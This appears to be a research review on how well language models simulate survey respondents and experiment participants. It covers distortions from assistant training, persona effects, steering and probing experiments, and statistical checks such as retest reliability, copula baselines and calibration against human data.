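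The benefit was much smaller in whole conversations, where the model played a confused student in a maths tutorial. A language model rated how closely each conversation resembled the real student's, again from 1 to 5. Steering raised the rating from 2.61 to 2.73. All of the gain came from writing style, while the rating for how the student worked through the problem stayed at 3.13. Describing the real student in the prompt had a much larger effect, raising the rating from 2.57 to 3.43 when the model also reasoned step by step.

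The next table shows how many of the student's messages contained four kinds of behaviour.

| | Real students | No steering | Steering at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Requests for clarification | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Misunderstandings rose almost to the human level, but doubt and mistakes moved further from it. The simulated students still asked for clarification twice as often as real ones. Steering therefore replaced some of the assistant's habits with exaggerated habits of a struggling student.

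Steering also made the students less individual. When the prompt described a student's writing style, steering at α = 0.3 lowered the similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20. A model also ranked four versions of each conversation, with different amounts of steering, by how clearly they showed the features in the student's profile. The unsteered version came first most often (35% of the time), and the most strongly steered version came last most often (38%).

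If the assistant role hid individual differences, moving away from it should have made them clearer. The result is inconclusive because the researchers pushed every student in the same direction, which could itself have made them more alike. But it suggests that the assistant role mainly affects manner, such as tone and willingness to cooperate. That fits the overly harmonious chatrooms and the simulated customers who rarely got angry.

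The assistant role explains exaggerated party differences less well. A model that stays helpful and polite whichever persona it is given should make Democrats and Republicans more alike. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a model may write what a user who fits a given description would like to read. That could account for wider gaps, but steering the model between the user and assistant roles doesn't test it.

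### Does assistant training make models worse at predicting people?

A more direct test is to compare models before and after assistant training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, participants see letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to indicate whether each is a real English word.

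For each response, a model assigns a probability p to what the participant did, and its loss is −log p. A lower average loss means better predictions. The researchers compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions that developers had trained further, and expressed the differences as Cohen's d, the difference in units of standard deviation.

Further training made predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small, but the average for instruction-tuned Qwen models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

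Narrower answers would produce some of this loss. Suppose people choose between two options 60% to 40%. A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives 95% to the more popular option has a loss of 1.23, because it gives only 5% to the option that 40% of people choose. Both models give the higher probability to the same option, so both are right 60% of the time. If training only made models more confident, their accuracy would stay the same while their loss rose.

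Binz and colleagues checked this and found that accuracy fell, so overconfidence can't be the only problem. Training must also have changed which answers the models prefer. The damage was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that training models to reason correctly stops them from reproducing the mistakes people typically make.

Further training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a Llama model further trained on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people better than before on tasks outside its training data (d = 0.28). The effect seems to depend on whether the training rewards the answers people actually give or good answers.

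Binz and colleagues also added information about each participant, such as age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results. This made almost no difference to predictions (d between −0.02 and 0.02) for both base and instruction-tuned models. It didn't help even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter.

That is weaker evidence against personas than it looks, because the models had another source of information about each participant. A transcript contains the participant's earlier responses, which may predict their next response better than their age does. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) gives a median length of 4,183 tokens for sessions in the earlier dataset, so a model often has a lot of behaviour to use. Checking only the first response of each session would show whether the added information helps when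 the model has no earlier responses.

The study does not establish whether training causes the distortions seen in simulated surveys. It measures how well models predict single responses, not how strongly answers correlate or how much members of a group differ, and recognizing words is very different from having political opinions.

### Where assistant training helps

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, seem at first to contradict this result. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests, and had each model predict how a group of people would distribute their answers. The score is

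S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

where P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction and U gives every option the same probability. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. (In practice, the researchers averaged the denominator over each dataset.) A perfect prediction scores 100, and guessing that all options are equally popular scores 0.

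On SimBench, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9. The contrast with Binz and colleagues' study is sharpest for Qwen2.5-72B. Its base version was the best model in that study but scored 13.3 on SimBench, compared with 27.6 for its instruction-tuned version.

The effect of assistant training depends partly on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and the base models did better once the normalized entropy of the human answers exceeded about 0.8. Normalized entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when all options are equally popular. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. Assistant training therefore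 lowers scores on the most contested questions, which are often the ones survey researchers care about.

Hu and colleagues also estimated that tuning lowered the score by 1.74 points because it narrowed the spread of the predicted answers. Its other effects more than made up for this, raising the score by an estimated 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better.

However, the researchers got predictions from the two types of model in different ways. For base models, they read the probabilities of the answer options directly. They asked tuned models to write out percentages, such as "Option A: 30%", because those models did much better that way. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from this difference in method rather than from the training.

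The difference also limits what the high scores show about simulated respondents. Each simulated respondent gives one answer, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* disputes that a tuned model can produce the right mixture of answers that way. A tuned model may predict the distribution of a population's answers well but fail to reproduce it when answering as one respondent at a time. Binz and colleagues' comparison scores both types of model on individual responses, which is closer to how researchers usually simulate a public, although its tasks are less like surveys.

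One pattern in the SimBench results points to assistant training. Even the best models did very badly on questions about Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) and on ratings of jokes, often worse than if they had given every answer the same probability. Hu and colleagues suggest that training for acceptable behaviour makes it harder for models to play people with unusual or disapproved views. The idea that models condense people gives no particular reason to expect failures on these subjects.

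### Base models with life stories

If assistant training causes most of the distortion, base models should be better at simulating people. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested base versions of Mistral-Small, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B. They generated long life stories by interviewing a base model with questions from the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States. They then matched the resulting characters by demographics to real participants in earlier experiments.

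The experiments used two games. In the dictator game, a person divides money between themselves and someone else. In the trust game, a person sends money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Americans tend to give more to members of their own party. The researchers measured this gap separately for Democrats and Republicans in two studies of each game, and the human gaps ranged from 0.65 to 2.46.

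The next table shows the average distance between the simulated and human gaps, calculated from the published results. Moon and colleagues tried three ways of listing demographics in the prompt, and the table includes the most accurate one for each model.

| Base model | Demographics only | Life stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.18 |

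With demographics alone, the base models made the party gap smaller than the human value in 59 of 72 cases across all three formats. Instruction-tuned models that play survey respondents from demographics make the gap too large. This suggests that assistant training contributes to exaggerated partisanship, but dividing money is a different task from stating an opinion, and the study did not test instruction-tuned models on the same games. The only direct evidence Moon and colleagues offer against instruction-tuned models is that these models predict human text from Reddit much worse than base models do.

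Besides giving the characters life stories, the researchers told them what year it was and used a procedure that repeatedly reminded them of their identity and party and filtered out implausible responses. Without these two additions, Mistral-Small's life stories produced average gaps of 0.33 and 1.14 in the two dictator studies, compared with 0.67 and 2.40 for humans. With both, the gaps were 0.72 and 2.38. The close match therefore depends partly on how much the prompt emphasizes party. The study compares only averages, so it can't show whether members of the same party differed from one another as much as real people do.

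Base models aren't free of distortion either, since Qwen's 14-billion-parameter base model also amplified correlations between questionnaires.

### When a stated fact becomes an instruction

Moon and colleagues' simulations also suggest that wording matters a great deal. The two dictator studies used different instructions, and the later study's instructions ended with a bold reminder of the other player's party. Switching to the later instructions raised the simulated party gap by 1.18 on average, while moving the date from 2014 to 2019 raised it by only 0.40. Real people may react to the reminder in the same way, so this isn't necessarily a distortion.

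*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* uses a stricter test, in which a stated trait shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a persona who likes risk and one who avoids it each choose between a bright orange phone case and a grey one. Models tend to choose different cases for the two personas. That may be a reasonable guess if the prompt says nothing about colour, so the researchers also tested prompts that state a preference ("strongly prefers muted, understated finishes") and prompts that say the person has none.

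They measured the shift as the total variation distance between the choices of the two personas and counted any shift above 0.15. Five open models made 477 sets of such choices. When the prompt stated a colour preference, at most 3.6% of the sets shifted with attitude to risk. When it stated that the person had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% shifted, depending on the model. The researchers call this difference the *neutrality gap*. The models could usually report the lack of a preference correctly even when their choices shifted with attitude to risk, so misreading the prompt doesn't explain the gap.

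The gap can change the result of an experiment. In another test, personas chose between a volatile and a stable investment fund. The prompt said that the brochure colours were random and that the person didn't care about colour. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, risk-taking personas were 95 percentage points more likely than cautious ones to choose it. When the researchers swapped the colours, the difference fell to 69.5 points. These are averages over five models, and only three showed a large effect.

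These results fit the idea that a model treats each stated fact as an instruction. "Prefers muted colours" can guide its choice of phone case, but "Has no preference" can't, so only the statement about risk is left to influence the choice. The idea also fits the finding that removing a few partisan statements from the personas reduced political division in the simulated social network.

These results fit the condensed-person account only in part. A model that reduced the risk-taker to a generally bold type would also give that person the orange case and might well ignore a statement of neutrality. But it should have some trouble with a bold person who likes grey, and the models had almost none, because a clear statement about a detail overrode the general type.

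However, the traits were linked. Stating a preference for muted colours also made some personas less willing to take risks. In the worst case, the difference in risky choices between risk-taking and cautious personas shrank to 76.5% of its original size. The associations between traits resemble those in the models' base versions, which suggests that they come mainly from pretraining text rather than assistant training.

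### When the model uses what it knows about the person

The same study offers some of the best evidence on how a model uses information about a simulated person. The researchers intervened on *attention*, the mechanism that lets a model use its activations at earlier tokens while processing a later one. They stopped the tokens of the answer options and the final decision from attending to the sentence about risk. This reduced the unwanted shift by 72% to 88%, and the models still reported neutrality correctly at least 97.7% of the time.

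Most of the shift disappeared after the intervention, so the model seems to return to the sentence about risk when it compares the options. If it had already stored a summary of the whole persona later in the prompt, that summary would still have been available and the shift should have persisted. Other measurements support this. Before the options appeared, the difference in activations between the two personas was almost unrelated to the direction that separates the two choices (cosine similarity below 0.10). After the model had read the options, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.95 for choices of colour.

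This is evidence against the model deriving every answer from a finished summary, but it is limited. Attention retrieves activations rather than words, so the activations at the sentence about risk could contain a broader summary of the person. A persona of one or two sentences also contains little to summarise. The experiment would be more informative with a two-hour interview, where it is harder to return to every relevant sentence.

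Blocking attention isn't a practical remedy because it also removed nearly all of the intended effect of risk on investment and sales decisions. The model uses the same route for the intended and unintended effects. Detailed backstories didn't solve the problem either, as 40.5% to 71.1% of the choices still shifted with risk.

The researchers had more success when the models answered on a seven-point scale. They identified and removed four directions in the activations that carried the unwanted difference between personas but not the intended one. This eliminated 56% to 86% of the unwanted shift in ratings and kept 86% to 99% of the intended effect. Removing random directions left both unchanged. When the models chose between two options, the method eliminated only 13% to 31% of the unwanted shift.

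This comes close to the test needed for the condensed-person account, because the researchers changed how the model represents a simulated person and an unwanted effect became smaller. It supports the view that a few directions link traits in the model, at least for ratings, which are common in surveys. But the personas differed in only one trait, so a few directions would be expected to capture the difference between them. The study also included no human data. People who enjoy risk may really like brighter colours, so some of the shift in these ratings may be realistic even though the prompt did not mention colour.

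### How much a label can tell anyone

Even the best possible method will often be wrong about a person if it has only their age, sex, race and party to go on. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hu and Collier in which the kinds of facts used in personas usually explained less than 10% of the variation in how people judged pieces of text.

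Fröhling and colleagues examined which facts are worth including in a persona, using four surveys from the United States and Germany and six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For 20 questions in each survey, they built personas from five of the respondents' other answers and compared the overall distribution of simulated answers with the real one. They chose the five facts in several ways, such as taking those most strongly correlated with the target question in the survey or those with the most similar wording, or asking the model which mattered most.

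The facts with the strongest correlations gave the best match. Facts the models chose themselves gave a worse match, and smaller models often chose different facts when asked again. Personas also worked better for questions that divided people than for questions most people agreed on, and the reverse was true without a persona. A model without a persona tends to give the majority answer, so it needs information about individuals to reproduce disagreement.

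This supports the explanation based on missing information, because the models clearly used relevant facts. But the researchers compared only totals, which can be right even when the simulated individuals are wrong. The study also didn't include personas built from randomly chosen facts. Any facts that differ between personas will make their answers more varied, which could by itself improve the match on divisive questions.

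Missing information explains why simulations predict individuals badly, but it can't by itself explain exaggerated group differences. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support each of two policies, and that the parties are the same size. A model that is given only a person's party and draws answers at these rates will reproduce the 20-point gap between the parties. Its answers to the two questions will correlate at just 0.04, because only party links them. If anything, missing information should make correlations too weak.

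Assistant training may also make the model overconfident. Suppose it draws supportive answers at rates of 80% for one party and 20% for the other. The party gap grows to 60 points and the correlation between answers to different questions to 0.36, although overall support is still 50%. If the researcher asks the same simulated people a question twice, their two answers will also correlate at only 0.36, which is low for real people. A thin label and moderate overconfidence would thus be enough to produce the combination that Bang and colleagues found in Qwen, even if the model never condenses anyone: exaggerated party differences, opinions that are too closely connected and answers that are too unstable.

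## How to test a simulation for this distortion

A researcher can check a simulated public for this distortion without looking inside the model if some real people have answered the same questions twice. Probing and steering come last because they can only explain a distortion already found by comparing the simulation with real people.

### Human answers the model hasn't seen

The two rounds of human answers should be far enough apart for people to forget what they said, but close enough that few have changed their minds. Ten days to two weeks seems reasonable. The questions should cover several unrelated topics, because answers within one topic are closely connected in real people too.

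The prompt must not contain answers to the questions being tested. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes personas built from people's 2025 survey answers, including whether their windows had been open in the past 24 hours. When a 2026 survey repeated this question, every simulated person gave the 2025 answer from their persona. The simulated figure was therefore 0.36, the same as in 2025, but the new human figure was 0.62.

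One safeguard is to split the data by date. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from answers that members of a Dutch survey panel gave before 2023, and tested them on the same people's later answers. This doesn't help if the model learned about the study from its training text. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, therefore call for evidence that the training text doesn't include the test material. Developers of the largest closed models rarely publish their training data, so the safest choice for those models is a survey conducted after the training data ends. Anthis and colleagues found that only one of the 53 studies they reviewed compared models with people on new material.

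### The error a perfect simulator would make

Two random samples of people will differ by chance, so even a perfect simulator would show some error. Researchers can estimate how much by repeatedly splitting the human sample in half at random and comparing every figure between the two halves. Bang and colleagues used 200 random half-samples.

If 800 people answer two questions that correlate at 0.30 and are split into halves of 400, the correlations in the two halves will differ by up to about 0.13 in 19 out of 20 splits. Chance could therefore explain a simulated correlation of 0.40, but not one of 0.57. Averaging over many pairs of questions makes smaller differences detectable.

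The human comparison should use as many people as the simulation does. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored real employees as if they were simulated, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 53 held-out people reached 0.825 and a group of 100 reached 0.886. (The 100 were also part of the sample that defined a perfect match, which probably raised their score.)

It also helps to test the chosen measure on a simulation known to be bad. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, drew the answer to each question independently, so each artificial person's answers were unrelated. A summary measure of correlations scored these artificial people about as highly as half of the real respondents. A high score on that measure would therefore be little evidence that a language model simulates people well.

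### Comparing several figures at once

The comparison should cover means, variances, within-group variances, correlations across topics and retest reliability. The example from the opening section shows why. In that example, the variance in real people's answers is made up of 0.30 from a shared part, 0.45 from an individual part and 0.25 from noise. Suppose also that party accounts for a third of the shared variance, or 0.10.

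Three hypothetical simulators all get the average answer to every question right. The first removes only the noise. The second removes the noise and half of the individual part. The third keeps the shared part and fills in the rest with random answers.

| | Total variance | Variance within parties | Correlation | Retest reliability | Correlation ÷ retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
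| Noise removed | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Noise and half the individual part removed | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Shared part plus random answers | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The random answers would pass a test based on correlation alone, and would rank above the simulator that only removed noise. They would also pass on both variances, so only the retest detects them.

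The other two simulators both score 1.00 on the retest, so it can't tell them apart. Dividing the correlation by the retest reliability can, because it gives the share of the *stable* variation that different questions have in common. This share is 0.40 for people and for the simulator that only removed noise, but 0.57 for the one that also lost half of the individual part.

With V for the total variance, r for the correlation and R for the retest reliability, one can even recover the three parts:

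shared part = V × r

individual part = V × (R − r)

noise = V × (1 − R)

For real people, the individual part is 1 × (0.75 − 0.30) = 0.45. For the three simulators, it is 0.45, 0.225 and 0. The shared part is 0.30 in every case, so none of them exaggerates people's general outlook.

Researchers should calculate these figures before adjusting the simulated answers to match human percentages. The adjustment would raise the second simulator's total variance from 0.525 to about 1, with a shared part of 0.57 and an individual part of 0.43. The model would then appear to have exaggerated people's outlook and kept nearly all of their individual views, when it had actually understated their outlook and lost much of their individual views.

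Real survey data won't separate into these parts this neatly, and genuine changes of mind make the individual part look smaller than it is. The formulas measure how much simulated people differ, not whether they differ in the right way, so Bang and colleagues' personas with invented deviations could pass every column of the table without resembling any particular person.

A further check compares whole sets of answers instead of pairs of questions. Kumagae and Kaneko measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the most similar *other* real person. Another human sample would score about 1. On 100 questions from the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, and the independent random draws scored 1.16. Some models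 produced only typical people, while others produced combinations of answers far from those of any real person.

Jia and colleagues grouped real people by their answers, did the same for their personas, and checked whether the groups matched. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored 0.011 or less on the panel's recurring questionnaires, and the best scored 0.133. They didn't compare this with a second round of human answers, so unstable human groups may explain some of the failure.

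### A baseline without a language model

If a simple statistical method scores as well as the language model, a good score isn't evidence that the model understands the people it simulates. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a *Gaussian copula*, which generates artificial people based on how often real people choose each answer and how strongly their answers to each pair of questions correlate. It doesn't process the wording of the questions or contain a model of a person.

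In one study, 37 language models simulated 100 employees, and the copula was fitted to data from the other 163. The best model scored 0.814 on the study's scale, and the copula scored 0.824. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.886.

The comparison somewhat favours the copula, which was fitted to human answers to the same questions, while the language models were given only a profile. The 163 people whose answers it was fitted to were also part of the reference sample. However, the profile seems to contain little useful information. When the researchers gave a copula the same 11 facts about each person, it scored 0.929 on held-out data, compared with 0.936 for an ordinary copula fitted to everyone.

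The score also misses part of the distortion. Its correlation component appears to check only whether the pattern of correlations is similar, so a model that doubled every correlation would lose nothing on that component. Researchers should therefore also report the amplification slope k. A much stricter test in the same study used a classifier to distinguish artificial employees from real ones. Given a random artificial employee and a random real one, the classifier would pick out the artificial one 99% of the time for the typical language model, but would do no better than guessing for the copula.

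The right baseline depends on what the simulation is for. For predictions about individuals, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares a model with the answer frequencies of other people and with a regression on the same profile. A copula can't be used for a question that nobody has answered yet, but a researcher could use the results of the most similar old question as a baseline. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the language model was much better than this baseline at ranking new questions by their average answer (a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22), but worse at ranking them by how much people's answers varied (0.31, compared with 0.43). This analysis was not preregistered, and the baseline was crude because it matched questions only by their wording. Still, a researcher could reasonably trust the model's averages but not its variances.

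### Changing the persona text

A simulation that depends on how the persona is phrased can't be trusted on the strength of a single prompt. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with several versions of each persona:

- *The same facts in different words.* When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė presented profiles as a paragraph instead of a list, the models' scores typically shifted by 0.05, and the two rankings of the models correlated at only 0.51. (The paragraph also left out two facts, so wording may not be the only cause.)
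- *More or fewer facts.* With only gender and age, the average score in that study was 0.67. Adding role and education lowered it to 0.61, and the full profile raised it to 0.70. A researcher who tried only one of these versions could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether detail helps.
- *A summary, with and without the original answers.* In Jia and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 matched 50.7% of people's answers to the recurring questionnaires from background facts alone, 52.1% with a written summary of their past answers added, and 53.1% when it also saw the most relevant past answers. The summary therefore left out something useful, though not much.
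- *A fact that contradicts the profile.* Adding the flood plain to the farmer's persona should raise her support for climate spending.

This way of testing simulations for caricature goes back to *CoMPosT*, a 2023 paper by Cheng, Piccardi and Yang. It compares a simulated person's text on a topic with two reference texts, one on the same topic with no particular person specified and one by the same kind of person with no particular topic specified. A caricature differs clearly from the first and is much closer to the second. For example, a simulated farmer who keeps returning to the harvest when asked about films would count as a caricature.

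This method avoids the expense of collecting human data, but without that data it can't show whether real farmers bring up the harvest when they talk about films. It is meant for written text. For survey answers, the variances and correlations are more direct measures.

### Does the same person behave consistently across tasks?

A simulated person can answer a questionnaire far too consistently and still behave in ways that don't match those answers elsewhere. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) surveyed simulated people about a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and about how open they were to persuasion. It then paired them for conversations, and another language model rated each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

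They ran six tests on nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Most models passed the two simple tests. With Gemma 3 12B, for example, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same opinion to 1.90 for pairs with opposite opinions. At most one model passed each of the four more demanding tests. Gemma's pairs reached 4.8 when both partners liked something, but only 2.6 when both disliked it. Telling both partners to take a firm stance made even opponents agree slightly more.

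These tests compare the models with theories about people rather than with real pairs in the same experiment, so we don't know how many of the tests people would pass. The model that rated the conversations may also have counted it as disagreement when both speakers rejected the same thing. But if a single internal summary controlled everything a simulated person did, the survey answers should have predicted the conversations well. The failures are therefore slight evidence against such a summary, and they fit better with a general tendency to be agreeable.

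### When simulated data count as evidence

Hullman and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests them. They argue that even a close match to human data in one study can't justify replacing people with simulations in another confirmatory study, because small errors can still bias the result if they are related to a variable in the analysis.

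Exaggerated party differences are this kind of error, because a simulation can get overall support right while greatly overestimating the effect of party. High accuracy doesn't prevent such errors. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a language model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the resulting estimates were off by about 30%, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

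They recommend *statistical calibration*, which uses a smaller human sample to measure the simulation's error and subtract it. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = simulated average for everyone − (simulated average − human average, for people with both)

Suppose 62% of a large simulated public supports a policy. Among 200 people who also answered for themselves, the simulation gives 58% and the real figure is 50%, so it overestimates support by 8 points. Subtracting that error from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 54%. This requires the 200 people to be a fair sample of the population, and it corrects only overall support, so a researcher interested in the party gap has to calibrate that separately.

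So far, adding simulated answers to human ones has brought only small gains. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision by at most as much as 1,275 extra human decisions would have. When estimating an average, simulated answers can multiply the effective sample size by at most 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. That is a 14% increase at r = 0.35 and a 4% increase at r = 0.2, which is about the correlation that the digital twins built from 500 answers achieved. Poor prediction of individuals therefore limits how useful a simulation can be, even for estimating an average.

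Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic and think researchers can already use simulations cautiously for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities may matter more than avoiding false positives. But one large comparison cited by Hullman and colleagues found that models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in 156 studies, and found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human data showed none. Some of these extra effects may be real but too small for the human studies to detect. Still, a model with both of these maximum rates would be useless for choosing what to test, since it would find an effect about equally often whether or not there was one. So even a pilot study needs a check on how often the simulation finds effects that aren't there.

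Anthis and colleagues also describe a problem they call *alienness*, which comparing answers cannot solve. A model may produce human-like results by a process unlike anything in people, and then fail in a new situation. Wu and colleagues ask only that researchers report variance alongside the mean and limit their claims to broad group patterns when the variance is too low. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed had assessed variance.

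### An experiment to join the three claims

If a simulation still fails after these checks, researchers can test whether an internal summary causes the distortion by editing the model's representation of a simulated person and checking whether the distortion shrinks while the answers stay accurate for that person. They need a model whose activations they can access. They also need people like the farmer, who hold some views that are unusual for their profile and whose personas include the reasons for those views.

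1. *Divide the people into two groups.* Use one group to train the probes and choose the strength of the edit, and keep the other for the final test. The final test should also use new questions.
2. *Check that the information is there.* Train a probe on the activations just before the model answers, and have it predict how far the real person's answer departs from the typical answer for their profile. It has to beat the wording floor, meaning the same prediction from the persona text alone.
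3. *Find the direction for general outlook.* For political surveys, this could be the direction u (with length 1) that best predicts how conservative a simulated person's answers are overall.
4. *Weaken it.* While the model answers as the farmer, replace her activations x with

 x′ = x − β⟨x − x̄, u⟩u

 where x̄ is the average over all simulated people. At β = 0.5, the edit halves her distance from the average person along u and changes nothing else.
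5. *Ask every question twice*, with and without the edit, and compare both sets of answers with the farmer's own.

A correlation between questions is a property of a population, so the farmer needs a measure of her own. For each question, let t be the typical answer for her profile, y her real answer and s the simulated one. Across many questions, one can fit the line

s − t = c + b(y − t)

If b is 0, the simulated farmer's departures from her profile are unrelated to the real farmer's. A reasonable ceiling for b is its value when the real farmer's second-round answers are used as s. With the variances from the example, and a profile that captures the whole shared part, the ceiling is 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64. A simulator that removed only the noise would also reach 0.64. One that kept her real departures but halved their variance would reach 0.45, and one that answered at random would score 0.

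After editing many people in the same way, researchers can calculate the correlations for the whole simulated public. Several results are possible:

| Correlation ÷ retest | Accuracy and b | Retest reliability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls towards the human value | Hold or rise | Holds | The general outlook was drowning out details the model still had |
| Falls towards the human value | Fall | Holds | The edit removed information the model needed |
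| Unchanged | Fall | Falls | The edit mostly added noise |
| Unchanged | Hold | Holds | The distortion comes from elsewhere, or u is the wrong direction |

Only the first result would connect all three claims. The probe would show that the model has the information, the edit would show that the model uses its summary of the person, and the comparison with people would show that using the summary distorts the answers. If the probe finds no trace of the farmer's unusual views, weakening her general outlook can't restore them and will only make her more like the average voter.

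As in other steering experiments, a push of the same size in a random direction, or along an unrelated trait, should not have the same effect. Strengthening the general outlook with a negative β should make the distortion worse. The experiment also needs a control that leaves the activations unchanged and uses a formula to move the simulated answers towards the average, because a statistical correction accounted for most of the improvement Bang and colleagues got with Qwen. If the formula reduces the distortion as much as the edit does and keeps the farmer's answers just as accurate, the improvement is no evidence that the model's internal representation of her caused the distortion.
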